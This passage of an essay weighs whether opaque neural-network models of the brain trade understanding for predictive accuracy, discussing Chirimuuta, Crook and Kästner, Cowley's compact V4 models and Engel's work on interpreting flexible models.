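That standard is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the core assumptions hard to refute. When one network fails to match the brain, a modeller can always blame its training data or architecture and try another. The standard also leaves open whether the networks that do match the brain explain anything.

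### The price of accuracy

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists are giving up understanding to get better predictions. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) discusses models that relate a cell's firing to something outside the cell, such as an image or an intended movement. She counts a model as understood if people can tell roughly what it will do without doing the calculation, which is much the same standard that Gao and Ganguli use.

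One of her examples is the decoder in a brain-machine interface, which uses activity in the motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each cell has a preferred direction and fires less the further the intended movement is from that direction. The decoder weights each cell's preferred direction in proportion to the cell's firing, then adds up the results.

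Suppose one cell prefers right, another prefers up, and someone intends to move diagonally. Each cell raises its firing by 7, which the method counts as 7 votes for that cell's preferred direction, so the decoded movement is diagonal. The method also assumes that cells' preferences are spread evenly over all directions, but they aren't. If a second cell also prefers right, there are 14 votes for right and 7 for up, and the decoded movement is only about 27 degrees above horizontal instead of 45. The cause of this error is easy to see, because the extra cell doubles the votes for right. In practice, the error matters less when the decoder generates movements in real time.

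Later decoders added a running estimate of where the movement was heading, which smoothed out noise. David Sussillo and his colleagues then trained recurrent networks to do the decoding. In their tests, a network moved the cursor faster and more accurately than the best earlier decoder, and day-to-day changes in the recordings affected it less. But nobody could tell from looking at the network how a cell's firing relates to the speed of the intended movement.

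Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision. Early models of cells in the retina and the first visual area of the cortex added up the light in one part of a cell's patch of the image, subtracted the light in another part, and converted the result into a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs. Adding inhibition between cells did not fix this. Trained networks did much better. One trained only on responses to flickering noise predicted responses to films of natural scenes fairly well.

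The simple models are easy to understand because they are nearly linear, somebody wrote down their formulas, and their assumptions about the cells suggest a wiring diagram. Chirimuuta argues that networks predict well because they fit complicated functions nobody specified, and that they lack these advantages for the same reason. She doesn't expect better interpretability tools to remove this trade-off. Even if someone wrote out a network's formula, it would have so many terms that nobody could see at a glance what changing one of them would do. She also thinks that the simple models, unlike a function hidden in a network, can help explain why cells compute one function and not another. One such explanation is that the function uses the cells' signals efficiently.

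She accepts that this makes understanding depend on models that are partly false. That is plausible for the population vector, whose users understand something real about how cells combine. It is less plausible for the early vision models when they are applied to natural vision, because someone who can easily predict such a model's response to a photograph will often be wrong about the cell's response.

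In arguing that the trade-off is permanent, she also assumes that an accurate formula must be long. Counting a network's terms doesn't establish this, since five circles were enough to predict the clock-arithmetic network's answers very well. Some cells in the cortex may have no short accurate description, but researchers can't tell without looking for one.

### Understanding the model and understanding the brain

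Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that complicated models are harder to understand than simple ones. But for neuroscientists, models are only a means to understanding the brain, and they could learn more about it from a complicated model than from a simple one.

Crook and Kästner illustrate this with two imaginary scientists, Alice and Bob, studying a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up the first two. He understands it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model gives the first four factors weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. She leaves out the fifth factor and sometimes mixes up the weights, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. If the third factor rises by 10, she expects the result to rise by 7, while Bob expects no change. They conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although she understands her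 own model less well.

The example shows that partial knowledge of a good model can be worth more than complete knowledge of a bad one. However, Alice can see which factors are in her model and roughly how much each matters, while a neuroscientist with an opaque network may have only its predictions. She would be like someone who sees Alice's answers but not the weights, and it isn't clear that such a person understands the behaviour better than Bob does.

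Crook and Kästner propose training a network on a task that animals face, comparing its behaviour with the animals', using interpretability tools to find out how it works, and testing the resulting hypotheses in brains. They consider the interpretability step necessary but also the most uncertain. As evidence that it can work, they cite a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image network that Olah studied. The detectors involve more than 50,000 parameters, but researchers could describe their algorithm in a few sentences and rebuild it by hand. Nobody trained InceptionV1 as a model of the brain, but Willeke and colleagues noticed that many of its units respond to the same sorts of pattern as cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. They proposed using this resemblance to predict how V4 cells respond to boundaries between colours.

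Researchers can also learn from networks without interpreting their weights. Crook and Kästner describe a study of working memory by Kozachkov and colleagues, who trained some recurrent networks with synapses that briefly change strength during use and others without. Both kinds could hold a memory despite distractions. The networks with changeable synapses lost this ability more gradually as synapses were removed, and their activity was more like activity in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. This is evidence about what such synapses are good for.

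There is no proof that opaque models must reduce understanding, and Crook and Kästner are right to reject the idea that greater accuracy always means less understanding. But they also say that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

### What a hard task rules out

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, whom Crook and Kästner cite, suggest another way a network can be useful. They think people can understand a complicated system through the goals and constraints that shaped it. A hard task has few possible solutions, so if a network and a brain can both do it, they probably do it in similar ways.

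Suppose a system has three settings with ten possible values each, which makes 1,000 combinations. If each requirement of a task rules out nine tenths of the remaining combinations, one requirement leaves 100 and three leave only one. Any two systems that meet all three requirements must then have the same settings.

But harder tasks usually need larger networks, which have more settings. With five settings there are 100,000 combinations, and the same three requirements leave 100. So a harder task narrows down the solutions only if its extra requirements rule out more solutions than the larger network's extra settings add.

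Networks and people can solve the same hard task differently. Many networks that are good at recognising objects in photographs rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. If a cat's outline is filled with the texture of an elephant's skin, people tend to see a cat, while these networks tend to classify it as an elephant. Cao and Yamins's argument is a good reason to start with networks that can do what the brain does, because a model that can't recognise objects can't explain how people recognise them. But we still need to check whether a particular network does it the same way.

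### A network small enough to read

Benjamin Cowley, who studies monkeys and flies, accepts that the black-box objection to network models is serious. He told Michigan Public (2026) that "we're very impoverished in our understanding" of both these AI systems and our own brains. He responded by finding out how small an accurate model could be.

In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded from V4 in three monkeys while showing them about 78,000 images in total. They built a large model with 60 million parameters by passing each image through an existing object-recognition network and then through a group of smaller networks trained on the recordings. They scored each model by how much of the variation in a cell's responses it predicted, after correcting for noise. The large model's median score was 0.60, while the best object-recognition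 network used in the ordinary way scored 0.45.

They then had the large model predict how the cells would respond to 12 million images, far more than any monkey could look at, and trained a five-layer network to reproduce those predictions. The researchers removed parts that contributed little, producing a separate compact model for each cell. These models had roughly 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model, and a median score of 0.55. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, a news item about the version that *Nature* published in February 2026, gives the final size as about a thousandth of the original. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), among others, had already compressed network models of V4, in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*.

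Cowley and colleagues tested the compact models by using them to choose images for later recording sessions. The photographs predicted to excite a cell most produced about 2.4 times its average response. The researchers also altered images in ways that people could barely see. Changes meant to excite a cell raised its response by 84% on average, and changes meant to quieten it lowered the response by 33%. The models were less reliable for images designed from scratch. They predicted that these would excite cells more than any photograph, but the best photographs tended to do just as well.

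The compact models are small enough for a person to see all their filters in one diagram. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The models used similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how they combined the results. When the researchers made all the models share their first three layers, ten filters per layer were enough to outperform the object-recognition network.

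The one model worked out in detail was of a cell that preferred small dots, but none of the model's filters detected dots. Four filters each detected one curved corner of a dot, and two others responded to long edges with inhibition. The outputs of the four corner filters landed on the same spot for a small dot and on different spots for a large one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four corner filters adds 1 and a small dot causes inhibition of 0.5. The total at the shared spot is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the model responds strongly. A large dot has longer edges, which might cause inhibition of 2. Each spot then gets input from only one corner filter, for a total of 1 − 2 = −1, which the network sets to zero. A tiny dot causes little inhibition but doesn't excite the corner filters enough.

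That is a mechanistic explanation of the model, and it counters the claim that a network must be as hard to understand as the brain. Cowley and colleagues also needed the opaque model to find this explanation. When they trained the small network directly on the recordings, it scored only 0.11, because there were too few recordings for it to learn general rules.

The compact model is slightly less accurate than the large one and much more complicated than a linear formula, so Chirimuuta could reply that there is still a trade-off. But a loss of 0.05 is small compared with the benefit of having a model that people can take apart. The more serious limitation is that nobody has shown that cells in a monkey's brain detect dots by combining corners, as the model's filters do. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026) write that researchers still know little about how V4 cells become selective for shape. Even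 the large model leaves 40% of the predictable variation unexplained.

Accurate models are useful for exploring cells even before anyone has explained the models. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a search through 1.2 million photographs for those that would excite or quieten V4 cells most. Low activity, like high activity, was found to reflect recognisable combinations of features. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) uses a compact "digital twin" of V4, trained similarly to Cowley's models, to study how the area represents shapes and textures. Experiments like these show what cells respond to, but not how their circuits produce the responses.

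### Good predictions from a wrong model

The neuroscientist Tatiana Engel has studied what can go wrong when people interpret a model because it predicts well. In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020), Genkin and Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data from processes they had specified themselves, so they knew the right answer. They found that many versions predicted the data equally well but did not match the process that had produced it. Engel told Nautilus in 2022 (*AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*) that such models can have features "not present in the system at all".

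Their models resemble a ball rolling over a landscape with some random jostling. If the landscape slopes steadily towards a decision, adding a small dip halfway down would barely change the model's predictions, because the jostling soon knocks the ball out of the dip. But a researcher interpreting the model with the dip might conclude that the brain pauses in an intermediate state before deciding.

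*Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* explains how these errors arise. Early in fitting, a model misses real features of the process, and later it adds false ones to match noise. The correct model appears somewhere in between, but testing predictions on new data doesn't reliably identify it. Genkin and Engel instead fit models to different samples of the data and keep the features that appear in all of them, because real features should be the same in every sample while noise should differ. Their method identified the correct model of the artificial data and found similar models in different samples of real recordings. It can't correct a mistake that every candidate model shares, such as assuming that one variable is enough.

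Chirimuuta suggests that when a model predicts better, this is probably because it is closer to the computation that the cells perform. Engel's results weaken this assumption, at least when researchers want to know what process produces a response. They are also a problem for Crook and Kästner's plan, because a neuroscientist could explain a network perfectly and the brain could still use a different mechanism.

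Engel's later work also shows that accuracy and clarity can go together. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, studied monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares and touched a target to answer. Cells in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, had very different patterns of activity. Some ramped up or down before the choice, and most did something more complicated. The researchers asked whether one hidden variable, x, could account for all of them. In their model it changes like this:

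dx/dt = −D × dΦ/dx + √(2D) × ξ(t)

Φ is the height of the landscape at x, so the first term pushes x downhill. ξ is random noise, and D sets its strength. Each cell has its own curve relating x to its firing rate.

Suppose x goes from 0 to 1 as a monkey makes a choice. A cell whose firing rate is 10 + 20x climbs steadily from 10 to 30. A second cell, whose rate is 10 + 80x(1 − x), climbs from 10 to 30 at the halfway point and then falls back to 10. Both rates depend on the same variable, even though the two recordings look unrelated.

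The program allowed the landscape and the curves to take any shape. For nearly all the cells it could fit, it found the same kind of landscape, with a steady slope down to the correct choice and a single barrier before the wrong one. On easier checkerboards, the slope was steeper and the barrier higher, which would make correct choices faster and mistakes rarer. Genkin and colleagues report that the model accounted for nearly all the variation in firing rates that any model could explain.

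This is a counterexample to a general trade-off between accuracy and understanding, but it involves a choice between two answers in a laboratory. Chirimuuta expects the trade-off mainly where scientists want predictions that hold in natural conditions. Predicting what a monkey will choose to eat in a forest, for example, may require many more variables.

### Prediction without explanation

Neuroscientists still disagree about how valuable prediction is by itself. Some researchers rank models on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that scores them against neural recordings and other benchmarks. Others are training very large networks on recordings from many cells, much as AI companies train language models on text.

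The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that neuroscientists could end up understanding neither the brain nor their model of it. As an example, it mentions a study in which researchers trained a transformer on calcium imaging, which records cells' activity as changes in light, and then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the transformer to look for features people could interpret. The essay calls it ironic that scientists now need models to understand their models.

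Studying a model of a model is fine in principle, as Cowley and colleagues did with their compact networks. But given Engel's results, a readable feature in the transformer can't count as a discovery about the brain until someone tests it there. A researcher could excite or silence the cells that the feature depends on and check whether the animal's behaviour changes as expected. Cowley and colleagues did something similar when they showed their chosen images to monkeys.

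The essay's main evidence comes from astronomy. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between the planets and their stars, its answers were nonsense. The law of gravity those answers implied also changed with the part of the data they examined. The network had learned rules that worked for the orbits in its training data, but not the single law that produced them all.

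This shows that a network can predict very well without having found the underlying principle. But the brain may not have a comparable principle. Newton's law is short and applies everywhere, while a patch of cortex may depend on many rules and a lifetime of learned facts.

The essay contrasts such networks with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which describe a nerve impulse with four variables. It argues that people can simulate a theory this compact in their heads. But Huxley spent days working through the equations on a mechanical calculator, and Nautilus quotes him as saying that his expectations were "very often" wrong. He still understood the nerve impulse better than almost anyone. Predicting a model's behaviour without calculation is therefore too strict a test of understanding, and it is unfair to apply it only to networks.

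*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, offers a better test. It describes causal explanations as predictions that stay true when someone intervenes in the system. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches. A program could learn to predict from the headaches which patients will improve. A painkiller would then make the program's predictions fail, because it would remove the headaches but not the improvement, whereas predictions based on dopamine levels would still be right.

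*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that the public, which pays for the research, would probably be content with accurate predictions without explanations if they led to treatments. But a treatment intervenes in the brain, and a network that has only learned which kinds of activity usually occur together may predict a healthy brain's activity very well and still be wrong about how a drug or an electrode will change it.
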